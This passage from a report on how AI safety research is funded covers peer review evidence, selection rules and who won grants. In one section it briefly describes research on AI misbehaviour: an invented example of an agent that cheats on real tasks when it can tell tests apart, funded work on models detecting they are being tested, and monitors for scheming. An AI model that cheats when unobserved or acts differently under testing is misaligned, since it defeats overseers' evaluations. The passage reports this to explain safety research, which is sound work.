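or about 77%. Now take a proposal for conceptual work that is equally strong on relevance, innovation, actionability and capacity, but has only a 30% chance on feasibility because the researcher can't yet describe her method. Her chance is

0.95^4 × 0.30 = 0.244,

or about 24%. If her idea were so original that it was certain to pass on innovation, the figure would rise only to 26%.

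Reviewers' judgments on different criteria are probably not independent, because reviewers who like a proposal tend to like everything about it. If the judgments moved together completely, any panel that passed a proposal on its hardest criterion would also pass it on the rest, so the proposal's chance of success would equal its chance on that criterion.

| Hypothetical proposal | Independent judgments | Judgments that move together |
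|---|---|---|
| 95% on all five criteria | 77% | 95% |
| 30% on feasibility, 95% on the other four | 24% | 30% |
| 30% on feasibility, 100% on innovation, 95% on the other three | 26% | 30% |

The assumption of independence matters a good deal for the solid proposal but very little for the conceptual one, whose chances depend on feasibility either way. A second stage widens the gap. If another panel applied the same criteria afresh with the same odds, the solid proposal would pass both stages about 60% of the time and the conceptual one about 6%. The sponsors could narrow the gap by advising on scope and method, but they only work with applicants who have passed the first stage.

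It is unclear how strictly UK AISI applied the rule. Asked which criteria were most decisive for the shortlist, it replied that it evaluated expressions of interest holistically, and that those most likely to succeed would be relevant, feasible, practical, technically sound and novel. The guidance for applicants sets no pass mark. If a proposal passes as long as it is not hopeless on any point, the rule excludes few people, and the 30% in the example is too pessimistic.

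Other funders combine judgments differently. ARM Fund, which aims to reduce risks from AI, describes its procedure in *Our grantmaking process*. One fund manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, other managers add their scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Each manager gives a single score for the whole application, so a manager can let a brilliant idea make up for a vague plan. One strong sceptic can still prevent a grant. Scores of +5, +5 and −2 average about 2.7, which exceeds a threshold of 2.5 but not one of 3.

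### Whether reviewers' scores predict good research

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of grant review comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In a 2015 paper, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 of its main research grants, awarded from 1980 to 2008. Nintil, a blog that reviewed the literature on grant review, described their sample as by far the largest.

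Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, adjusting for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, previous grants, career stage and institution. Each application had a percentile score that ranked it against others from the same year, with lower scores being better. After adjustment, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations to the resulting papers, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

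The reviewers in Li and Agha's study evidently learned something from reading the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs. If they had merely rewarded famous applicants, their scores would not have predicted citations after accounting for the applicants' histories. Controlling for past publications reduced the estimated loss of citations associated with a worse score from about 20% to about 15%, but also controlling for experience, earlier grants and institution hardly changed it further.

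Reviewers' scores also predicted exceptional papers. Li and Agha estimate that a score ten points worse was associated with about 16% fewer papers among the 5% most cited of their year, and about 22% fewer among the top 0.1%. Lars Lefgren, an economist who was not involved in the study, told Science News that reviewers "on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

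*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalyses the same data, but covers only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Within that group, the scores predicted productivity poorly. According to the paper, agencies have to choose within this range because success rates are often as low as about 10%.

The two results are compatible. Ten points is a wide gap, but the choice near a funding cutoff is usually between proposals only a few points apart. Li and Agha's estimates imply that a grant at the 8th percentile would receive about 5% fewer citations than one at the 5th. Luck and other factors matter far more, since the median grant in their sample received 116 citations and the average was 291.

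Li and Agha also studied only funded grants, so they could not tell what the rejected applicants would have achieved. *Registered report protocol*, a plan for a study of reviewer agreement, quotes a recent review of the whole literature that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance" and attributes much of this weakness to disagreement between reviewers.

### How often reviewers agree

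A reviewer's score is a poor guide to a proposal's quality if another competent reviewer would have given a very different one. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, tested whether reviewers agree by reproducing the NIH's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality, either in their numerical ratings or in their written comments. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

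Funders usually hope that discussion will resolve disagreement between reviewers. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and researchers usually treat 0.8 as reliable. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between different panels. Discussion had brought the members of each panel to a shared view, but another panel discussing the same applications would have reached a different one. A funder should therefore not treat agreement within its moderation board as evidence that the board's choice was right.

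All 25 applications in the experiment had won NIH funding, some only after revision. Pier and her colleagues therefore showed that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, but did not test whether they can recognise bad ones. Other evidence suggests that bad proposals are easier to judge. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for weaker applications and 33–35% of the time for the best. Some of the difference arises because unfundable scores cover a much wider range than fundable ones, so two reviewers can differ a lot about a weak application and still both reject it.

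Reviewers agree more at some funders than at others. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals and not from the reviewers. According to *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, earlier research had found values from 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programs of the US National Science Foundation. At the Austrian Science Fund, values in six research areas ranged from 0.38 to 0.55. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement in those EU programs, which fund researchers' training and mobility, even between the independent assessments that experts made before they met. This may be partly because most of the proposals were strong.

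Nobody has found an easy way to make reviewers agree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examined whether disagreement was associated with reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, and the depth of the review. Several of these associations were statistically significant, but most of the effects were small. If that holds elsewhere, AISI or Schmidt Sciences could choose its reviewers more carefully and still get widely different scores.

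### The penalty for novelty

Disagreement among reviewers is more of a concern if it affects some proposals more than others. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether it does by running a real grant competition at a leading research university. They assigned evaluators to proposals at random, in 2,130 pairings, so that no administrator could affect a proposal's marks by choosing a friendly or hostile reader.

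One question in the paper was how a reviewer's own field affects the score. According to Foss's (2014) summary of an early version, in *Evaluating New Ideas*, evaluators treated proposals more harshly the closer these were to their own field, perhaps because specialists see more of the flaws. Scientists often suspect the opposite, that reviewers favour their own specialty.

They also measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's medical keywords had never appeared together in the earlier literature. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), a working paper from the same project, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. The penalty remained after adjusting for differences in the proposals' quality. Doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority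 of it, and the tests suggested that the cause was what evaluators knew, not a strategic wish to hold back rivals.

In a competition that funds a tenth of its applicants, a difference of 4.5 percentile points could move a proposal from the 8th percentile to the 12th or 13th, where it would not be funded. The same difference would rarely decide the result if half the applicants were funded. A funder that wants original work will therefore lose more of it if its success rate is low.

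### How far findings from medicine carry over

The evidence of disagreement among reviewers probably applies to AI safety, since studies have found low agreement in several countries and well outside medicine. Reviewers of AI safety proposals may have even more to disagree about, because an economist, a cryptographer and an alignment researcher could easily differ over how to judge a method and how likely the danger is.

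The evidence that review scores predict success is much harder to apply to AI safety. Li and Agha could measure success by citations and patents because these roughly track the influential and useful medical research that the NIH wants. AI safety funders want to prevent harm from future systems, and nobody can count the disasters that a grant prevented. Citations are not a reliable substitute, since a benchmark that lacks construct validity can still gather hundreds of them.

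Even with citations as the measure, a program the size of the Alignment Project could not check its reviewers' judgment. Suppose it split its 60 grants into the 30 with better scores and the 30 with worse ones. If citations varied as much as they did for NIH grants, and scores predicted them equally well, the better-scored half would average roughly 70 more citations per grant. But chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 150 citations. AISI would need many more grants, or many years of results, to tell whether its panel had done better than chance.

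The finding about closeness is harder to apply to AI safety. If it held there, a professor from a distant field would not necessarily be a harsher judge than an alignment researcher. But the medical researchers in the experiment probably shared ideas about experiments and evidence even when their specialties were far apart. A professor who reads an essay about the goals of future machines may share much less with its writer. The outside reviewers of MIRI's papers were unimpressed, even though few of them worked on such problems.

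The novelty penalty matters most for the Alignment Project, which wants researchers to connect fields that have had little to do with each other. A proposal that uses cryptography to define an honest AI system would count as highly novel by the keyword measure. AISI's criteria include innovation, which may offset some of the penalty, but reviewers still have to recognise that an unfamiliar combination is promising.

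### Lotteries, champions and funding people

Some problems arise from how funders combine scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, observe that science agencies typically base decisions on a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and another 10, 8 and 2. The first wins, with an average of 7 against 6.7, even though one reviewer gave the second full marks.

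A champion rule would let one enthusiastic reviewer get the second proposal funded. Denmark's Villum Foundation has tried this in one of its programs by giving each reviewer a "golden ticket" that guarantees funding for one proposal of their choice. The rule suits conceptual work because an applicant needs to convince only one reviewer that the question is a good one. It also makes it easy for a reviewer to fund a friend, which is a concern in a field as small as AI safety.

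Pier and her co-authors recommended a modified lottery, in which reviewers eliminate the weaker proposals and chance decides among the rest, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. The idea rests on evidence that reviewers recognise weak proposals more reliably than they rank strong ones. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began allocating some small grants this way in 2022. A lottery among AISI's shortlisted applicants would have made only a modest difference, since AISI had already turned away about seven in eight applications at the first stage. A lottery would help conceptual researchers only if reviewers didn't eliminate their proposals for having an unfinished method.

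In the most recent British experiment, applicants review one another's proposals. UKRI (2026), the umbrella body for the country's research councils, is trying this system, called distributed peer review, in a call for AI research, and the Dutch Research Council is also trialling it. UKRI expects faster decisions and more reviews of each proposal, without having to recruit an external panel. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, which the UK government updated in June 2026, gives the rules for an application portal whose name matches the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facilities for AI. Applicants there agree to review up to five other applications and have three to four weeks to do it.

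Distributed review could suit AI safety because it would give more newcomers a say. But applicants review one another's proposals, so they have a reason to mark down their rivals, and the organisers have to guard against that. The mix of reviewers would also depend on who applied. If nine in ten applicants ran experiments on language models, a philosopher's proposal would usually go to one of those experimenters.

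A funder can also choose people instead of projects. In a 2011 paper, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared accomplished medical researchers funded in two ways. Some had appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which supports scientists for several years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Others had ordinary NIH grants for projects defined in advance. The HHMI researchers later produced high-impact papers at a higher rate.

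HHMI didn't choose its researchers at random, so the economists matched them statistically with similar scientists. Some of the difference may still come from qualities that HHMI noticed and the economists could not measure. The blog Nintil found the selection puzzling because being female seemed about four times as predictive of being chosen as publishing a lot. The blog suggested several possible reasons, including that the rest of the funding system overlooks talented women. Until we know what HHMI was selecting for, it is hard to say how much of the researchers' later success came from the freedom it gave them.

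AI2050 is the closest equivalent to HHMI among the newer programs, but Schmidt Sciences gives its early-career fellows an award for a three-year project, and its staff assess proposals as well as candidates. A fellow probably has more freedom than the holder of an Alignment Project grant, who reports on milestones every month. But the HHMI evidence concerns people who had already excelled, so it gives no reason to think that funding people rather than projects would help newcomers, who have even less chance when funders judge the person than when they judge the idea.

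### What review is good for

A defender of review can accept nearly all of these findings. If reviewers are better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones, they still save a funder from its worst mistakes, and a program with 800 applicants needs some way to reject most of them. Reviewers from established disciplines also catch errors that people in a young field might miss. A statistician would notice that a lie detector's test set contains far too many lies, and a complexity theorist could find a gap in a proof about debate.

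Review also limits favouritism, which is a danger in AI safety because applicants, advisers and grantmakers have often worked together or lived in the same few cities. A grantmaker who relies on knowing who cares about alignment will struggle to separate merit from familiarity. UK AISI considered conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, and its rule on sponsors kept people who had grown attached to a proposal out of the final decision. AI2050 has weaker protection because its reviewers see only nominated candidates.

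People within the AI safety community want better review too. *An alignment journal*, a plan for a new publication, criticises academic venues as slow, opaque and wasteful of expert effort. It also criticises forums for lacking depth, filtering and a form of certification that outsiders can recognise. The founders intend to match each paper carefully to reviewers and to ration experts' time. Their plan covers papers, not grants, but funders draw on the same small group of people. Few people understand both the mathematics and the alignment problem, and many of those who do will be applying for the same money. A funder that excludes everyone with a conflict of interest may have to rely on reviewers who know the subject less well.

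## Who has been funded, and who pays for the rest

Most of the people who passed these reviews work at universities, and no complete award list includes anyone without an institution. The awards include a good deal of formal theory and a little philosophy. It is harder to learn why these people won, because funders publish the winners but hardly anything about the applicants they rejected.

### Awards by type of host

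The newer funders have published two complete lists that give a host organisation for every recipient, one for the 20 Systemic Safety Grants and one for the AI2050 fellowships. The table counts each award once, under the first organisation named beside it. It groups research institutes, national laboratories and other public bodies with non-profits. Anyone without an organisation beside their name would count as unaffiliated. For comparison, the last row covers 11 grants from the AI companies' AI Safety Fund.

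| Awards | Total | University | Institute, public body or non-profit | Company | Unaffiliated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 20 | 17 (85%) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AI2050 fellows, 2025 | 28 | 25 (89%) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AI2050 fellows, 2022 to 2025 | 99 | 91 (92%) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| AI Safety Fund, one cohort | 11 | 4 (36%) | 5 | 2 | 0 |

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the three exceptions among the Systemic Safety Grants are the Alan Turing Institute, the research centre of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, and Newton's Tree, a company that works on AI in hospitals. Companies also took part as junior partners. King's College London, for example, shares a grant on training workers with Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics.

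Schmidt Sciences lists the astrophysicist Shirley Ho, an AI2050 fellow, under both the Flatiron Institute and New York University, and counting her under the university would raise the university group to 26 of 28. The only company in four years of fellowships is Limn, run by Tobias Rees, a 2023 senior fellow.

The AI Safety Fund's awards look quite different. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for recipients that include the non-profits Apollo Research, SecureBio and FAR.AI, and the companies Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights. The projects have highly measurable results. They include benchmarks for laboratory work, a study of how well people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI, and monitors that check an AI agent for signs of scheming. A funder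 can therefore require a testable method without giving most of its money to professors.

Eleven awards are too few to prove much, and the subjects the fund chose help explain who received them. Specialist firms and non-profits already test AI systems for biological and cyber risks, whereas few firms study the mathematics of debate between AI models. The fund had also said it planned to support independent researchers, but every recipient in this cohort is an organisation.

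### Awards by method

Projects are harder to classify by method than by host, because a title often gives the subject but says little about how the researchers will study it. For the Systemic Safety Grants, a project counts as conceptual or as formal theory only if its title or the institute's summary shows that this is its main focus. By this rule, one of the 20 projects is conceptual and none is formal theory. The other 19 test, build or study something, from AI agents that play games to judges' use of AI. Two of those 19 also include plans for certification, which may involve proofs.

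The roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang lead the conceptual project, "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model", at Oxford. Chang has long argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Suppose someone cannot decide between a career in law and one in philosophy. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year from the law firm would settle the matter, but it usually doesn't. A system that scores every option on a single scale cannot represent such a choice, so it picks the option with the higher score. A system that recognised parity could instead leave the decision to a person.

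A government program has therefore paid for philosophy, although Chang already had an established reputation, a chair at Oxford and a colleague who builds robots. AI2050 has funded more philosophers than any other program here. At least six of its 99 fellows are philosophers, including John Tasioulas at Oxford, Karina Vold at Toronto and Atoosa Kasirzadeh at Carnegie Mellon. All six joined between 2022 and 2024, and the 2025 cohort appears to have none. Schmidt Sciences also paid for an international seminar for philosophers who study how AI should behave.

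Schmidt Sciences described the projects of only the seven senior 2025 fellows when it announced them, so nobody can work out what share of all the fellows uses each method. Ganguli is the clearest theorist of the seven. He wants to develop analytic theories of how language models reason and learn, and he also shares an Alignment Project grant with Silverstein. Sheila McIlraith at Toronto is studying how an AI system could understand the beliefs and intentions of others. The question has a long history in philosophy, but she aims to build systems that can do this.

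Even less can be counted for Schmidt's dedicated safety awards, because Schmidt Sciences features 47 projects by title, without hosts, amounts or dates. Twenty-seven belong to its first safety program and 20 to the call on models that use more computation while answering. Most titles suggest experiments. For instance, "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models" borrows the psychologists' term for people changing their behaviour because someone is watching. A few suggest theory, such as "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses" and "Fundamental Limitations of the Test Time Compute Paradigm". One, "What Counts as Contamination?", begins with the definitional question of when a model has seen so much material like a test that its score no longer means anything.

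The amounts vary widely. Ohio State's *Event Recap* mentions $500,000 for three of the university's researchers working on AI safety and $92,364 for another who studies safety at inference time, when a trained model produces its answers. Schmidt Sciences had promised summer 2026 decisions on its larger call, but in late September its page on trustworthy AI still featured no projects from that call. Those awards would show how strictly it applies its rule about validity arguments.

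### The Alignment Project's first round

The Alignment Project had the largest pool of applicants. According to the AI Security Institute, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most about 7.5% of applications succeeded.

| Program | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 101 | 60 | at most 7.5% |
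| Systemic Safety Grants | over 300 | 82 | 20 | at most 6.7% |
| AI Safety Fund, one cohort | over 100 | not stated | 11 | at most 11% |

The Alignment Project and the Systemic Safety Grants had similar success rates but rejected people at different stages. The Alignment Project rejected about 87% of applicants based on a short expression of interest, which AISI's own staff judged, and then funded 59% of those who wrote a full proposal. The hardest stage for its applicants was therefore persuading AISI's alignment team that their idea mattered. The Systemic Safety Grants shortlisted 27% of applicants and funded about a quarter of those.

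The success rate also depended on how much money was available. The 60 projects shared £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. At that average, the £15 million the program began with would have funded 33 projects, or about 4% of applications. OpenAI's £5.6 million, which went to proposals the program had already vetted, would have funded about 12. Between a third and a half of the winners may therefore owe their grants to donors who joined after the launch.

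The awards are also concentrated in fewer countries than the applications. The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, so applicants from at least 34 countries won nothing. Some of the coalition's partners fund researchers in their own country. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects that will each receive $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. CIFAR is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

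Funders and hosts have described 11 of the Alignment Project's awards, including the four Canadian ones, in their own announcements. These awards went to people at universities and research institutes and to one non-profit. Hosts with press offices are the most likely to publicise an award, so shares calculated from these 11 would be a misleading guide to all 60 awards. The 11 do show that several kinds of theory received funding.

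### What some of the grants pay for

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of the most theoretical projects. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a good outcome, and information design, the study of how to reach such an outcome by choosing what each person knows. The textbook case of mechanism design is a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, because nobody gains by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them.

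Bergemann and Morris want to apply these tools to AI systems that companies have already deployed. Part of the project models how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another part concerns what the AI Security Institute calls memory design. Developers can decide what an AI system remembers, which employers cannot do with their employees.

An invented example shows why that could matter. An AI agent gains 1 unit whenever it cheats on a real task without anyone noticing, and loses 20 units if it cheats on a task that was secretly a test. An agent that remembers its testing period, and knows that it is over, will cheat. Now suppose the developer keeps testing and wipes the agent's memory after every task, so that it can't tell tests from real work. If a share *q* of its tasks are tests, cheating pays on average only when

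(1 − *q*) × 1 > *q* × 20,

which means only when *q* is below 1 in 21. If a little over 5% of the agent's tasks are tests, it does better by behaving well everywhere.

An economist can check this reasoning without any view about AI risk, so it is legible in the sense used here. But the result no longer holds if the agent can recognise a test from its content. The Alignment Project also funds experiments on whether models can do this. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping will study models' ability to detect that someone is testing them. Their grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years.

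The grant to LawZero is the least conventional of those the AI Security Institute described. LawZero is a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and it is building a system called Scientist AI. One component tracks the source and reliability of information on the web so that the model can separate facts from opinions and avoid picking up undesirable human habits. In another part, one model proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible because it hopes that a system with few aims of its own has little reason to deceive anyone.

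LawZero's grant is for building something, but the project depends on conceptual work. To train a model to have less agency, the team needs a measure of agency, and researchers do not agree on one. If the measure captures only how often the model takes visible actions, a checker could score as having little agency while still favouring hypotheses that served a hidden aim. Schmidt Sciences raises the same construct validity problem about tests of honesty. A funder that paid only for work on settled concepts could not have supported LawZero. However, a researcher with the same idea but no team or reputation would have found it much harder to meet the criterion on capacity.

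Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI had rules on conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that he took part in the decision. Even so, when funders turn to established scientists for advice, those scientists or their organisations will often be among the strongest applicants. The established funders have long had the same difficulty.

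Of the remaining awards, Stanford professor Benjamin Van Roy's is the closest to old arguments in the AI safety community. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes his plan to formulate a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, a question that writers on web forums have asked in prose for years. Van Roy is also part of a project led by the statistician John Duchi on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a grant to Smolin and his fellow economist Piotr Dworczak for a project on misalignment and trust between people and AI.

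One of the Canadian grants went to Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, who will estimate the rates of failures so rare that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal them. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a laboratory that tests 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Statisticians already have methods for this kind of problem, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. According to Brooks, researchers who evaluate language models have so far made too little use of such methods.

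Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, will study whether further training can reliably correct a model that has gone wrong after its release, or whether developers need more basic safeguards. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, will train models on simulated data from high-energy physics because, unlike with ordinary text from the web, the people who generate the data know exactly which hidden quantities produced it and can check whether a model has learned them.

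None of the 11 projects consists of a prose argument. Several take a question first raised in prose arguments and turn it into a theorem, a statistical estimate or an experiment, usually under a professor whose discipline already had the method.

### Why the lists cannot show what funders prefer

The zeros in the unaffiliated column don't prove that funders reject independent researchers, because the number of awards to a group depends on how many of its members applied as well as on how funders treated their applications.

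Suppose that none of the Alignment Project's 60 awards went to an independent researcher, and that the funder treated everyone alike, with a success rate of 7.5%. If 20 independent researchers had applied, the chance that all of them would fail is

0.925^20 = 0.21,

or about one in five, so their absence would mean little. If 100 had applied, the chance would be about 0.04%, and the funder would have some explaining to do. The AI Security Institute has published the number of institutions that applied, but the announcement of the winners doesn't give the number of independent applicants.

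The same uncertainty applies to conceptual work. Researchers who plan to write essays may see that a call asks for a defined methodology and decide not to apply. The list of winners would then look the same as if they had applied and been rejected. In one sense the funder is still responsible, since its wording discouraged them. But a funder whose reviewers reject good conceptual proposals needs different reviewers or criteria, while a funder that receives no such proposals needs a different call, or perhaps only better advertising.

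Because AI2050 relies on nominations, outsiders can see almost nothing of its selection process. If the nominators mostly know professors, the committee will mostly see professors and could choose them without preferring them.

Even a complete list can misclassify people, because it records their host institution. If the software engineer from Leeds had won a grant after a university agreed to employ her for six months, the table above would have counted her as a university researcher. A few winners may therefore have been independent until they won, despite the zeros in the table. A philosopher who joins an experimental team can also be missed, because the title describes the experiment.

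AISI could settle much of this by publishing, for each stage of a round, how many applications came from each type of host and how many were mainly conceptual. If essays made up 10% of applications but 3% of both the shortlist and the awards, that would show they were failing at the first reading. If they made up 1% at every stage, we would need to explain why so few people applied. These figures would not identify rejected applicants, and AISI must already hold most of the data, since applicants had to give their organisation's details.

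### What became of the second round

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute told applicants to expect a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. By mid-August it had replaced this with a notice that said only that it might offer "further academic grant programs", and it gave no reason for the change. No successor appears to have opened by early October.

Meanwhile, some of the staff behind the Alignment Project had left the government. In June, several members of AISI's alignment team, including Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, founded a non-profit called Resolution (at first named Sequent) with researchers from Timaeus, a small organisation that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. The second round may have fallen through because the people who would have run it had left, but a change in budget or priorities could explain AISI's notice equally well. The timing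 fits the first explanation, though neither the notice nor Resolution's launch announcement mentions a link.

The other AISI programs offered little in its place. At the end of May 2026, the AI Security Institute described the Systemic Safety Grants as closed, with the 20 projects under way. Its grants page still invited proposals to the Challenge Fund, but it also listed dates for webinars held in 2025, so it did not reliably show whether the fund was still making awards.

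The Alignment Project's existing grants continue in the meantime, and the ELLIS team's two years of funding run into 2028. Who can apply to the next program depends largely on what AISI means by "academic". If it means only universities, LawZero would not be eligible, and neither would an independent researcher hosted by a small charity. The Challenge Fund set a broader precedent by accepting both academic institutions and non-profits.

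### The established funders' money

Coefficient Giving has made a grant for theory on a scale that none of the newer funders has approached. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called it his organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

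At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift, the Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million, so the base of Resolution's grant is three times what the whole coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists gave to 60 projects. The grant is also a sharp increase for Coefficient Giving. In 2024, when it was still Open Philanthropy, it gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder.) The Alignment Project was larger than that when it launched in 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million, but a year later Coefficient Giving was far ahead again.

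Coefficient Giving also moved faster, taking six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to a confirmed grant, while the Alignment Project took about five months from its deadline to its first awards. Coefficient Giving was deciding about a group whose leaders had long records in the field, and a public body that has invited applications from anyone in the world cannot rely on such records to choose.

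Resolution is easy for outsiders to assess by almost any standard. Its founders include Irving, who helped develop the main technique that companies use to train chatbots on human judgments, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics. Resolution plans to pursue several lines of theory at once, including debate between AI models, learning theory and game theory, and to have AI systems do much of the work. The founders argue that theory suits automation because even a partial proof separates real progress from apparent progress better than experiments alone. They also think that working together will help researchers use partial results from one area to fill gaps in another. For example, learning theory might show whether ordinary training ever reaches the safe equilibria that game theorists have proved for debate.

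The founders also acknowledge that models still lack the judgment to choose which theorems to prove, and that good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Choosing definitions is conceptual work. If AI systems make proofs easy to produce, the people who decide what "honest" or "misaligned" should mean in a theorem will become more valuable. Resolution includes agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, among the areas it is excited about. So it will pay for conceptual work, but its own staff will do that work as part of a program meant to produce theorems and experiments.

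The grant helps researchers without a post less than its size suggests. Resolution expects to hire experienced people rather than those who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that this may reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. The base grant includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers, some of which may go to independents. The engineer from Leeds might do better to apply for an engineering job at Resolution, but would then no longer be independent.

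Coefficient Giving also seeks out professors. Ohio State presented it alongside Schmidt Sciences at an event on research funding for faculty. The old and new funders therefore compete for many of the same people. Someone whom Schmidt Sciences turns down for lacking a university post can't assume that the effective altruist funders will support them instead.

Smaller established funders come closer to that role. The Long-Term Future Fund makes many of its grants to individuals, which AISI's terms exclude. These grants often cover a few months' living costs while the recipient finishes a project or learns a new skill. The fund can make them more easily than a private foundation can because it belongs to a public charity. Manifund, a charity that runs a funding website, lets people post proposals in public, and donors choose which to support. Manifund has given some specialists budgets to donate,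 so a proposal can be funded if it convinces just one of them.

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly supports organisations, and a project without charitable status generally needs a sponsor. But its procedure favours proposals that excite at least one adviser over those that all advisers find acceptable. Like the Villum Foundation's golden ticket, this should suit unusual conceptual work, if the writer is backed by a charity.

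It is unclear how much of these three funders' money reaches individuals, and less clear how much pays for conceptual work. The second amount can't be worked out from their totals, because a single grant to an organisation may cover essays, theorems and office rent. Still, the three differ from the newer funders in what they will consider. A researcher with an unfinished question and no host organisation can apply to the Long-Term Future Fund or Manifund and get a decision on the idea, whereas the Alignment Project would first have asked for an organisation's registration number.

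## Why the newer funders choose this way

The newer funders give two explanations for their choices. Schmidt Sciences says that AI development lacks a mature science, and AISI says that it wants established disciplines to work on alignment. Both funders also hint that they are supporting work others neglect. Other explanations are inferences. The funders may lack staff who can judge unconventional research, have to account for public money, or favour the kind of science their leaders practised. They may also want to keep their distance from effective altruism.

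More than one of these explanations can be true, so it helps to ask what each would lead a funder to do and what it could not explain.

| Explanation | Stated or inferred | What it would lead a funder to do | What it could not account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lacks a science | Stated by Schmidt Sciences | Demand valid tests from every applicant | Requiring a host organisation |
| Other disciplines should join | Stated by AISI and its partners | Pose theoretical problems for newcomers | Turning away independent researchers |
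| Others fund the rest | Partly stated | Avoid subjects that already have rich backers | Requiring a host organisation |
| Public money needs defending | Inferred | Require a legal entity, checks and reports | A dislike of theory |
| Too few in-house judges | Inferred | Leave selection to outside experts | Staff making the first cut |
| Leaders' backgrounds | Inferred | Favour the fields those leaders know | Rules about hosts and payment |
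| Distance from effective altruism | Inferred | Avoid the movement's people, money and forums | Partners and advisers from that community |

### AI development as alchemy

In the agenda for its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences wrote that frontier AI development "resembles alchemy more than a mature science". Researchers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that desirable properties will emerge. They get impressive results but can predict little about how a model will behave in new conditions. When Schmidt Sciences announced its first 27 safety projects, Stu Feldman, its chief scientist and president, called the program "a movement to energize the scientific community into action".

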